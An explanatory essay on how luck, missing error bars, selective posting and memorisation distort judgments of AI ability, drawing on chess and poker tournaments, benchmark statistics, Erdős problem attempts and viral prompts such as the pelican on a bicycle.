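The 7–1 score counts points, and one backgammon game can be worth several. The match apparently took only five games, of which BKG won four. If two players were equal, one or the other would win at least four of five games three times in eight. As a rough guide, the exact 95% confidence interval for BKG's chance of winning a game runs from 28% to 99%, so the result is consistent with Villa being the better player.

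Luck probably helped the backgammon program BKG beat the champion, Villa. Berliner told Bishop, in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, that "the dice favored the program" and that beating such a champion takes luck. Berliner was an intermediate player but rated the program slightly below their own level. Later analysis also indicated that Villa had played better in the match. The win was a milestone because it proved that a program could beat a champion over a short match, but it did not show that BKG was the stronger player.

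TD-Gammon, a later program from IBM, had a much better test in 1998, when it lost a 100-game series to the world champion by eight points. Even if every game had been worth a single point, luck alone would typically have moved the margin by about ten points. The series therefore showed that the two were close in skill, but not which was better.

In poker, luck can hide a difference in skill for thousands of hands. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* covers a contest between nine models that each started with $100,000. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that after 3,799 hands, o3 had won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 $33,641 and Grok $28,796.

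The tables had blinds (compulsory bets) of $10 and $20. Human players' results in this form of poker often have a standard deviation of around 100 big blinds per 100 hands. If the models' results varied about as much, luck would typically move one model's total by some $12,000 over the contest. The $3,050 gap between first and second place is far too small to show that o3 was better than Claude. But Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, which is very hard to explain by bad luck.

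Organisers can reduce the effect of luck without playing many more hands by dealing the same cards again with the players' seats swapped. A statistical method called AIVAT corrects each result for the luck of the cards and can reach the same precision with about a tenth as many hands. In backgammon, analysts can judge the moves instead of the score, as they later did with Villa's match.

### Kaggle Game Arena

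Readers can compare short matches directly with long ones in Kaggle's Game Arena, because the eight models in its streamed knockout of August 2025 also appeared on its leaderboard.

Knockout matches lasted up to four games, and 2.5 points were enough to advance, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. PedroPinhata (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that all four quarterfinals ended 4–0. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 then beat o4-mini 4–0 in the semifinal and Grok 4 by the same score in the final. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place.

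*Elon Musk's Grok loses to Sam Altman's OpenAI in AI chess tournament* (The Independent, 2025) presents the final as a simple contest between two companies. But the 4–0 result alone is compatible with a true win rate as low as 40% for the winner, and equal players would produce a four-game sweep by one side in one of every eight matches. o3's 12 straight wins are much stronger evidence that it was better than its opponents as a group.

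Every model on the leaderboard played every other, but sources differ on how many games each pair played. Before the event, Google promised "over a hundred matches" between each pair. Afterwards, Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quoted the organisers as saying "40+ matches per pairing". tontuftechies' blog post *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025) gives 40 games, 20 with each colour. The organisers' later statement describes games already played, so about 40 is more likely for the first leaderboard.

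A direct match of 100 games has 80% power to detect a gap of about 100 Elo points, while a 40-game match has that power only for gaps of about 160 or more. Each model on the leaderboard also played all the others, which adds information, although games against far weaker opponents add little.

The table compares the eight models' results in the knockout. The ratings are Kaggle's estimates of human-equivalent strength, based on games against weak versions of Stockfish.

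| Model | Knockout | Order on the leaderboard | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Winner | 1 | 1686 |
| Grok 4 | Runner-up | 2 | 1395 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Third | 3 | 1343 |
| o4-mini | Fourth | 4 | 1109 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Lost in quarterfinal | 5 | 667 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Lost in quarterfinal | 6 | 664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lost in quarterfinal | 7 or 8 | – |
| Kimi K2 | Lost in quarterfinal | 7 or 8 | – |

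The top two ratings come from Chessdom and the others from the tontuftechies blog. The tontuftechies post gives Grok 4 almost the same rating as Chessdom does, but rates o3 at 2500 and calls it a grandmaster. That is probably an error, since the same post later describes all the models as far below expert level.

The two methods agree on the first four places, which is much better than one might expect from a knockout. This is partly because the gaps between the models are large. With a lead of 291 points, o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4, and the stronger model in such a pairing usually wins a four-game match. Seeding also helped. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) reports that the organisers seeded the bracket using preliminary test matches.

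Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which met in the other semifinal, were only about 50 points apart on the leaderboard. If that was the true gap and no games were drawn, Gemini would win a four-game match outright about one time in five, and more than a third of matches would end 2–2. If Gemini had advanced, the final and perhaps the runner-up would have been different, with the models' skill unchanged.

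Google added poker and the party game Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. In Werewolf, players try to work out through conversation which of them are secretly on the other team. A model's results depend on its role and teammates as well as its own play, so a fair ranking needs many games with different roles and teammates.

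For poker, Google again combined a streamed knockout between eight models with a separate leaderboard, which it scheduled for 4 February, after the final. In Vals AI's separate *Poker Agent* benchmark, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 received the highest rating. These ratings can't be converted directly into human players' ratings.

Google runs Game Arena and also makes the models that led two of its leaderboards, so independent results are useful. In a copy of chessbenchllm's list stored in November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 after 51 games and GPT-5.2 is rated 1072 after 62, both at their high settings. Their rating intervals are hundreds of points apart. The nine highest-rated language-model entries are all newer versions of Gemini, but several have played so few games that their order means little. For example, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium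 setting, has an interval of 2038 to 2449 after 13 games.

### Error bars in benchmarks

A benchmark score is also an average over a limited sample, and readers often see it without a confidence interval. Miller noted in 2024 that the crowd-voting site Chatbot Arena had made confidence intervals popular for Elo ratings, but most question-and-answer tests still lacked them. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

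Leaving out the intervals can reverse the apparent result of a comparison. Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 percentage points on mathematics, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on coding and 2.7 on multilingual problems. Only Galleon's lead is clearly distinguishable from chance, although Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, and the interval for Galleon's lead is 1.2 to 3.8 points. The coding test has only 164 questions, and its interval runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon. The multilingual result is also compatible with no difference.

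Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when both have taken the same test. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so this comparison removes some of the noise, much as playing each opening with both colours does in chess. Even then, under Miller's fairly typical assumptions, a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference.

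The same AI system can score differently each time it answers the same questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs the benchmark once before and once after a change could easily mistake a chance difference of 2 or 3 points for an improvement.

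Setting the temperature to 0 did not get rid of the variation. The software that runs the models still introduces small differences, such as in rounding, and an agent that writes one word differently early on may try a different solution. The setting can also change how well a model performs. One model solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at 0. Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise.

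A new set of problems could move the scores further, and this matters most at the top of a leaderboard. The model in first place is often both good and lucky, so its score tends to be too high, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models on each sample.

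On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. When they resampled the tasks, the two leaders came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26.4%. They could not tell the top 13 entries apart.

Researchers tested the correction by choosing the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, correcting the leader's score cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

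The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. A model announced as the new "best" may therefore hold a lead that a fresh set of tasks would reverse.

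## Which results get posted

A leaderboard shows the losing models' scores next to the winner's, so a statistician can estimate how much luck contributed to the winner's score. Readers of a posted demonstration can rarely make such an estimate, because they see only one of the results that could have been posted. When some results are more likely to be posted or seen than others, the resulting distortion is called a *selection effect*. It can make a model look much better or much worse than it is, even if every post is accurate.

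### From the first game to the headline

Selection starts with the user, who may try again after a disappointing result. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The chance is the same whether one user makes all 200 tries or 200 people try once each.

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analysed eleven independent attempts by a language model at one problem under identical conditions. Only one attempt reached the correct answer. If someone had posted only that transcript, readers would have seen a real success without knowing about the ten failures.

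The player then decides whether to post, the platform decides how many people see the post, and journalists tend to pick up what has already spread. The effects of these choices compound. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people play a model that wins 5% of its games, and each stops after a win or after three games. About 143 of them will get a win. If half of those people post it, while only one in 50 of the others posts a loss, the site receives about 71 wins and 17 losses. If the platform then shows each win to ten times as many people as each loss, about 98% of what people see is wins, even though every post is honest and the model loses 95% of its games.

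### Failures go through filters too

By the same arithmetic, a model that wins 95% of its games can look weak if people keep playing until it loses and prefer to post the losses. In Wong's *The Edge of Mathematics*, an interview from early 2026, Tao describes the two audiences as a big crowd who badly want AI success stories and an "equal and opposite crowd" who want to dismiss all progress.

The Reddit forum r/stupidAI collects only failures. If a chatbot makes a ridiculous mistake in one conversation out of 10,000 and has 10 million conversations a day, the forum has 1,000 possible posts a day. If the company makes such mistakes ten times rarer, there are still 100 a day, enough to keep the forum busy, and its readers might not notice the improvement.

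Readers can't solve this problem by following both the people who post a model's successes and the people who post its failures. If they see equal numbers of each, they learn something about how eagerly people post them, but very little about how often the model succeeds.

### Selection in medicine and news

Selective reporting is unusually easy to measure in medicine, because regulators know about trials that journals never publish. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the published literature. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result. Judging by the published literature, 94% of the trials had succeeded,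 but the FDA's figure was 51%.

I expect posts about AI to be at least as selective as reports of clinical trials, because a lost chess game in a chat window is easier to forget than a trial, which is expensive and leaves records.

Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman examined almost 7,000 New York Times articles in *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012). Articles that were surprising or that inspired awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to reach the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad articles were less likely to. If posts about AI spread similarly, a brilliant win or an absurd blunder is more likely to be shared than a game that went about as expected. However, the study measured which newspaper articles people emailed, and today's feeds may work differently.

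### What a win should do to a reader's beliefs

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if a stated rival claim is true. Suppose one person says a model wins 50% of its games against some opponent, and another says it wins 5%. A tester announces a single game in advance, and the model wins. The win had a 50% chance under the first claim and a 5% chance under the second, so it favours the first by 10 to 1.

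We apply the ratio to a starting belief expressed as odds. A reader who gives the first claim a 20% chance and the second 80% starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by the ratio of 10 gives odds of 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%.

Now suppose somebody plays 20 games and will post a win if there is one. From the post, the reader learns only that the model won at least once in 20 tries. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5^20, or practically 100%, under the first claim, and 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, under the second. The ratio is only about 1.6 to 1, which raises the reader's probability for the first claim from 20% to 28%.

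| Games behind the posted win | Chance of at least one win if the model wins half | Chance if it wins 5% | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 6.1 | 61% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 | 52% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.0 | 20% |

The hidden losses matter even more than the table suggests. If the player says the model won exactly one of the 20 games, the evidence favours the 5% claim by about 20,000 to 1, because a model that wins half its games would almost never win only one in 20. The same win can support either claim, depending on what the reader knows about the other 19 games.

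A reluctance to post losses is not always a problem. If a reader follows one player, knows that the player played one game, and sees a win, the ratio is still 10 to 1, even if the player would not have posted a loss. It becomes a problem when the reader could have seen a win from any of a thousand players, because at least one of them was almost certain to win under either claim.

These calculations compare only two possible win rates, but the model's true rate might be another, such as 20%. A more careful reader would spread the starting belief over many rates. The calculations also treat the games as independent, but a model may solve one problem every time and another never, in which case retrying the second wouldn't help.

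### Attempts on the Erdős problems

Mathematics has some of the best records of unsuccessful AI attempts, largely because mathematicians complained that such records were missing. After OpenAI's mistaken announcement about the Erdős problems in October 2025, many more people tried AI on Thomas Bloom's list of them. Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track the results.

In a January 2026 Mastodon post, Tao (2026) called the bias against reporting negative results one of the biggest obstacles to estimating AI's true success rate. Users have little incentive to report that a model made no progress, and such a report is less likely to go viral. This is an expert's judgement about what spreads, not a measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

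The January post also recommended a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both successful and unsuccessful attempts. Tao used it to estimate that the true success rate on Erdős problems was a percentage point or two. More than 600 problems were open, so even that rate would produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions, mostly to the easier problems. If a dozen solutions were announced one at a time over a few weeks, readers could easily think the whole list would soon be solved.

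On the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model claimed to have a solution, so counting those labels gives the number of claims rather than confirmed proofs.

Press coverage sometimes includes the failures too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that Neel Somani had used the model to solve problem 281, and its headline included the fact that most attempts still fail. Somebody later found an earlier solution in the literature, though the model's argument was different.

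#### One project, four success rates

The fullest account from this period is *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Google DeepMind. The team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. The agent's checking procedure marked 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians examined these and reached a clear verdict on 200.

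Of those 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the correct ones answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. That left 13. The team found existing solutions in the literature for nine of these, and the other four seemed to be new. The team's experts thought none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

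All of the following rates describe this one project.

| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A technically correct answer, among those graded | 63 of 200 | 31.5% |
| A correct answer to the intended question, among those graded | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| A correct answer to the intended question, among all problems tried | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |
| A seemingly new solution, among all problems tried | 4 of 700 | 0.6% |

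Someone writing a press release could truthfully have cited the first row, and a sceptic could have cited the last. The last two rates could be slightly too low, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the agent's checker had rejected. The count of new solutions could be too high, since the team may have missed earlier solutions. Further searches had already cut that count from nine to four, so if the team had announced each solution as soon as it looked new, it would have had to withdraw five of the nine.

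Feng and colleagues highlighted these figures on Tao's advice. They add that stories about AI speeding up science tend to leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier work. Even a complete list of attempts may not show those hours.

#### OpenAI's announcements in August and October 2026

The rates from the winter describe models that newer ones have far surpassed. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said "yes we did try other major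 problems without success", but did not say how many.

When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, it also said that its model had attempted about 4,000, a figure The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported directly under the headline. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The release therefore covers about 9% of the problems attempted, and the full solutions about 6%.

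Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" and note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%. The two rates could both be right, since a success rate depends on which problems people choose to try. But a reader who had seen only the earlier figure would have expected about 1,800 results from 4,000 attempts.

### When one success is enough

For some claims, selective posting doesn't matter much. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. Other mathematicians could check the counterexample themselves. It would be valid however many times the model had failed first, and it shows that a system of this kind can find one.

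The same goes for other claims that a system did something once, as long as luck is a poor explanation and the success is easy to check. A proof that passes a computer check meets that standard, even if the other 3,999 attempts failed.

A single success doesn't show whether the model will succeed again or what that would cost, which people usually also want to know.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They built a benchmark for Epoch AI that counts failures as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult ones. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

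The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost per resolution at roughly $10,000, about 40 times as much, because the budget also has to cover the attempts that fail. That may still be a bargain for an answer to an important open problem, but a post that gave only the first two figures would suggest that a few hundred dollars is enough.

They also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, which brought the number of conjectures it resolved to five. Its reliability was uneven. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and the remaining two in one of three attempts each. On 56 others, it failed in all 172 completed attempts. Announcements of the five successes would have looked equally impressive, but a user who needed the answer in one try could have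 relied on the model for only two of them. The five resolutions cost more than $220,000 in total, an average of more than $44,000 each.

For its October release, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Including unsuccessful attempts, the total would be about 32 hours per result if those attempts took equally long. They may well have taken longer, since a model can stop when it finds a proof but may otherwise keep going until its budget runs out, as Astra did on the benchmark's other 66 conjectures.

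Counting successes over time can also mislead. If ten times as many people try a model on open problems this year as last year, the number of solutions may rise even if the model stays the same. To show that models have improved, someone has to test old and new ones on the same problems under the same conditions.

### Finding the missing denominator

**How many tries were there?** The count should include abandoned games, discarded prompts and attempts with other models. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing used among the things that announcements often leave out. If the poster does not answer, a reader can work out how many tries would make the result unremarkable. A model that wins 5% of its games has a better than even chance of winning at least once in 14 games, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69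 tries for the same chance. The reader can then judge whether that many tries seem plausible, as they usually do for a quick puzzle in a free chatbot.

Someone who honestly reports a single attempt may still be the lucky one among thousands who tried. Searching for the same task with words like "failed" or "couldn't" can turn up other attempts, though most people who failed will have written nothing. Organisers can avoid mixing lucky outside attempts with controlled results by labelling them separately. The web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has separate labels for official runs, Epoch AI's extra attempts and solutions from elsewhere. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions across all sources, with or without AI. We can't infer that any model would score 17 out of 68 with one attempt at each problem, because nobody knows how many outside attempts there were.

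This kind of selection can go unnoticed even in a small, fixed contest. In the second round of First Proof, which tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online, AI solutions to seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. A problem counted if any of four AI systems passed, so possibly no single system solved all seven.

A posted result is easier to weigh if someone announced the test first, because the announcement fixes the task and the number of attempts before the result can influence either. In the first round of First Proof, outside mathematicians chose the ten problems, and OpenAI shared its model's attempts in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. Readers knew the final count would be out of ten. Announcements are less useful if the poster makes many and quietly deletes the ones for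 tests that go badly, so it helps if other people keep copies.

The poster's history is often the best guide to whether they would have posted the opposite result. Grant Slatton first reported that GPT-4 "cannot play chess" and later that another OpenAI model could, which gives some reason to think he would have posted either result. Karthik Tadepalli published the games of every model tested, including a game that lasted four moves. A forum that accepts only failures would not have shown its readers any successes, however many there were.

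## What success or failure in one game says about other abilities

Suppose a posted chess win is genuine, the model played without help, and it usually wins such games. A reader may still want to know what the win implies about other tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a contract. We often guess at a person's other abilities from one we have seen. Someone who plays good chess can almost certainly learn draughts, because following rules, remembering a position and thinking ahead help in both games.

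Success at one task is a much less reliable guide to a language model's other abilities than to a person's. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on simple tasks with letters. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the exact length of a word or random string 95.8% of the time, but succeeded only 0.5% of the time when it had to copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a long document. A person who can count the letters in a word could also do the second task, with enough patience.

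*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a similar gap in a model that repeatedly failed at a task involving chess positions. The model was extremely good at coding and had already loaded a chess library, but did not use it to check whether its positions were valid. A human programmer would probably have thought of that after the second or third failure.

### What people infer from a few answers

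People seem to expect an AI's ability to vary less between topics than a person's, as participants did in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). The study had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of another person or an AI system. Those who got no feedback put the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and the other person 0.8 points above.

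In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of how it will do on another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

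For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change. They trained a small language model on the judgements to predict when people would revise. Its predictions averaged a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A posted failure may therefore lead more people to revise their estimates than a posted success.

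Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. In one mismatch, people who saw Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it failed at the arithmetic.

In principle, a better model can be less useful if users overestimate what else it can do. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who tries both may give the first model only arithmetic and the second all kinds of mathematics. The second model would then make more mistakes, even though it can answer everything the first can.

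The evidence that this happened with GPT-4 is weaker. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4's answers matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When the researchers gave wrong answers 99 times as much weight, GPT-4 came last, but all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. These scores show more clearly that GPT-4 lost its lead than that it did worse than the other models.

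#### Easy mistakes and hard successes

If a person fails an easy question, we reasonably doubt that they can answer a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason the same way about ChatGPT. The researchers gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and the adults averaged 67%. But ChatGPT missed about one in five questions, whether people found them easy or hard.

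In the next experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on these questions and 222 predicted another person's. When a question was 10 percentage points harder for people, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, though they should hardly have lowered it for ChatGPT. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard question than when it solved an easy one.

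These beliefs can lead to bad decisions about when to use AI. In another experiment, participants assigned questions to a human or an AI. The humans got 78% of the easy questions right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best strategy was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 practice decisions with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers described the same AI as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

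Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a test with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless answers that were further from the question. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 39% of the second.

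Beating an old console game on its beginner level sounds easy, so ChatGPT's loss in the Atari match looked like proof of general stupidity. Readers can make the opposite mistake and overestimate a model when it solves a problem that would defeat most people.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found related mistakes among 240 people who worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI had a different fixed accuracy in each task, but people carried over too much of their estimate from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified.

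*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than AI's choices. Participants leaned toward their own preferences to a similar extent in both cases, which apparently works better for predicting people than for predicting AI.

### Memorised games and puzzles

A success is also weaker evidence of ability on other tasks if the model remembered the answer. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination is a bigger problem for short puzzles than for whole games, because a model can memorise a one-word answer completely. In chess, a model may have memorised the first ten moves of a popular opening from thousands of published games, but most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before.

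A tester can look for memorisation by changing the task in a way that should matter little to a skilled player. The table gives four ways to do this in chess.

| Change | How to make it | What would suggest memorisation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual opening | Start from a rare but balanced position, and include the moves that led there | Much weaker play than after a popular opening | The model may imitate odd moves in the record |
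| Changed rules | Swap the starting squares of the knights and bishops, and explain the change | Moves that make sense only in the usual setup | The new game may be harder for anyone at first |
| Renamed pieces | Call the knight a "lantern" and define every name | Errors that disappear when the usual names return | The instructions are longer and easier to misread |
| Fresh instances | Use puzzles from games played after the model's training data ends | A lower score than on older puzzles of equal difficulty | The new puzzles may be harder after all |

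Changing a task can also make it harder, so the tester needs to compare the model's results with those of human players. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary chess puzzles but only 50% of puzzles with a changed rule, while human players of similar strength fall from 80% to 70%. The added difficulty for people accounts for 10 points of the model's 30-point drop. The other 20 might come from memorisation or from some other trouble the model has with new rules.

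Models rarely lose all of their skill when a task becomes less familiar. As Ananya describes, researchers asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in both base 10 and base 9, where the answer is 100. GPT-4 did far better in base 10 but still beat chance in base 9. It seemed to have some general skill at addition, helped a lot by familiarity with base 10.

Testing a model on larger instances of the same problem can also be revealing. Nouha Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on some multiplication problems and tested it on others. It was nearly perfect on the problems it had seen but did poorly on the rest. Even when its final answer was right, the intermediate steps were sometimes completely wrong. GPT-3 is an old model, but checking the steps is still useful when a model shows them.

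But unfamiliar material can sometimes be easier. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. The models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. Language models read text in chunks called *tokens*, and a typical token covered 3.2 characters of the English words but only 1.9 characters of the random strings. The smaller chunks apparently made individual letters easier to track. A tester who expected memorisation to lower scores on random strings would have missed this effect.

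### Three viral prompts over time

#### The letters in "strawberry"

The original claim was that even the largest models kept answering that "strawberry" has two r's. The usual explanation is that models process text as tokens instead of letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4 splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and splits it differently in capitals. To count the r's, the model must have learned how each chunk is spelled.

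Systematic tests show that the problem extended beyond one word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several small open models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, counted letters correctly only about as often as random guessing would (33% of the time). In the tests by Larni and colleagues, models with reasoning switched off gave the correct length for 97.7% of single-token English words, but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which may explain part of the drop.

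By August 2025, leading models answered the original question correctly. Rabe and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that recent models still made mistakes on small variants. Developers may have trained models on the famous question, or models may have become better at counting in general while still making some mistakes. Either explanation would fit these results, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the training data.

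Because the question is so popular, some models may even have learned the wrong answer from the many web pages that quote it. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces a possible example, in which a model reasons about "strawberrry", spelled with an extra r. The model correctly counted four r's, but then repeatedly questioned that count and wrote that "strawberry" has two.

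#### A pelican riding a bicycle

Since October 2024, Simon Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing SVG code, a text format for pictures. He began this partly as a joke and calls it "deeply unscientific", but the pictures became a regular part of online discussions about new models.

*What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) says that even the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans on bicycles. It argues that a developer who trained for the prompt would get caught, because its model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI also denied such training, writing "we do not hill climb on svg art". Some people have tried to sabotage any such training. Willison (2026) links to one example, Steve Cosman's collection of images presented as pelicans on bicycles, one of which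 shows a bear on a snowboard.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran the test that Willison had proposed. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, producing 1,008 pictures. An AI judge rated them from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of the 48 combinations. After adjusting for the difficulty of each combination, Castillo found no clear sign that any developer's model was unusually good at drawing a pelican on a bicycle. The largest advantage was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and chance could easily explain it.

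The test could have missed a modest effect, since the estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. Castillo does not mention that it would also miss equally heavy training on pelicans by all seven developers. The adjustment compares each developer with the average of all seven, so the combination would only have looked easier. The combination's low place in the unadjusted ranking makes this less likely, but pelicans on bicycles may be hard to draw even with practice. Castillo does point out that the test cannot detect training on SVG pictures in general, which Google openly does. Better pelicans from such training would reflect a real improvement in drawing with code.

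Newer models are much better at drawing a pelican on a bicycle. In November 2026, Willison (2026) praised Gemini 4 Carbon's drawing, which gave the pelican a sailor hat and a "funky but workable" bicycle. The simple prompt is now less useful for comparing leading models than it was when most of them could not draw the bicycle's frame.

#### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 the Mastodon user Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* says sceptics took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

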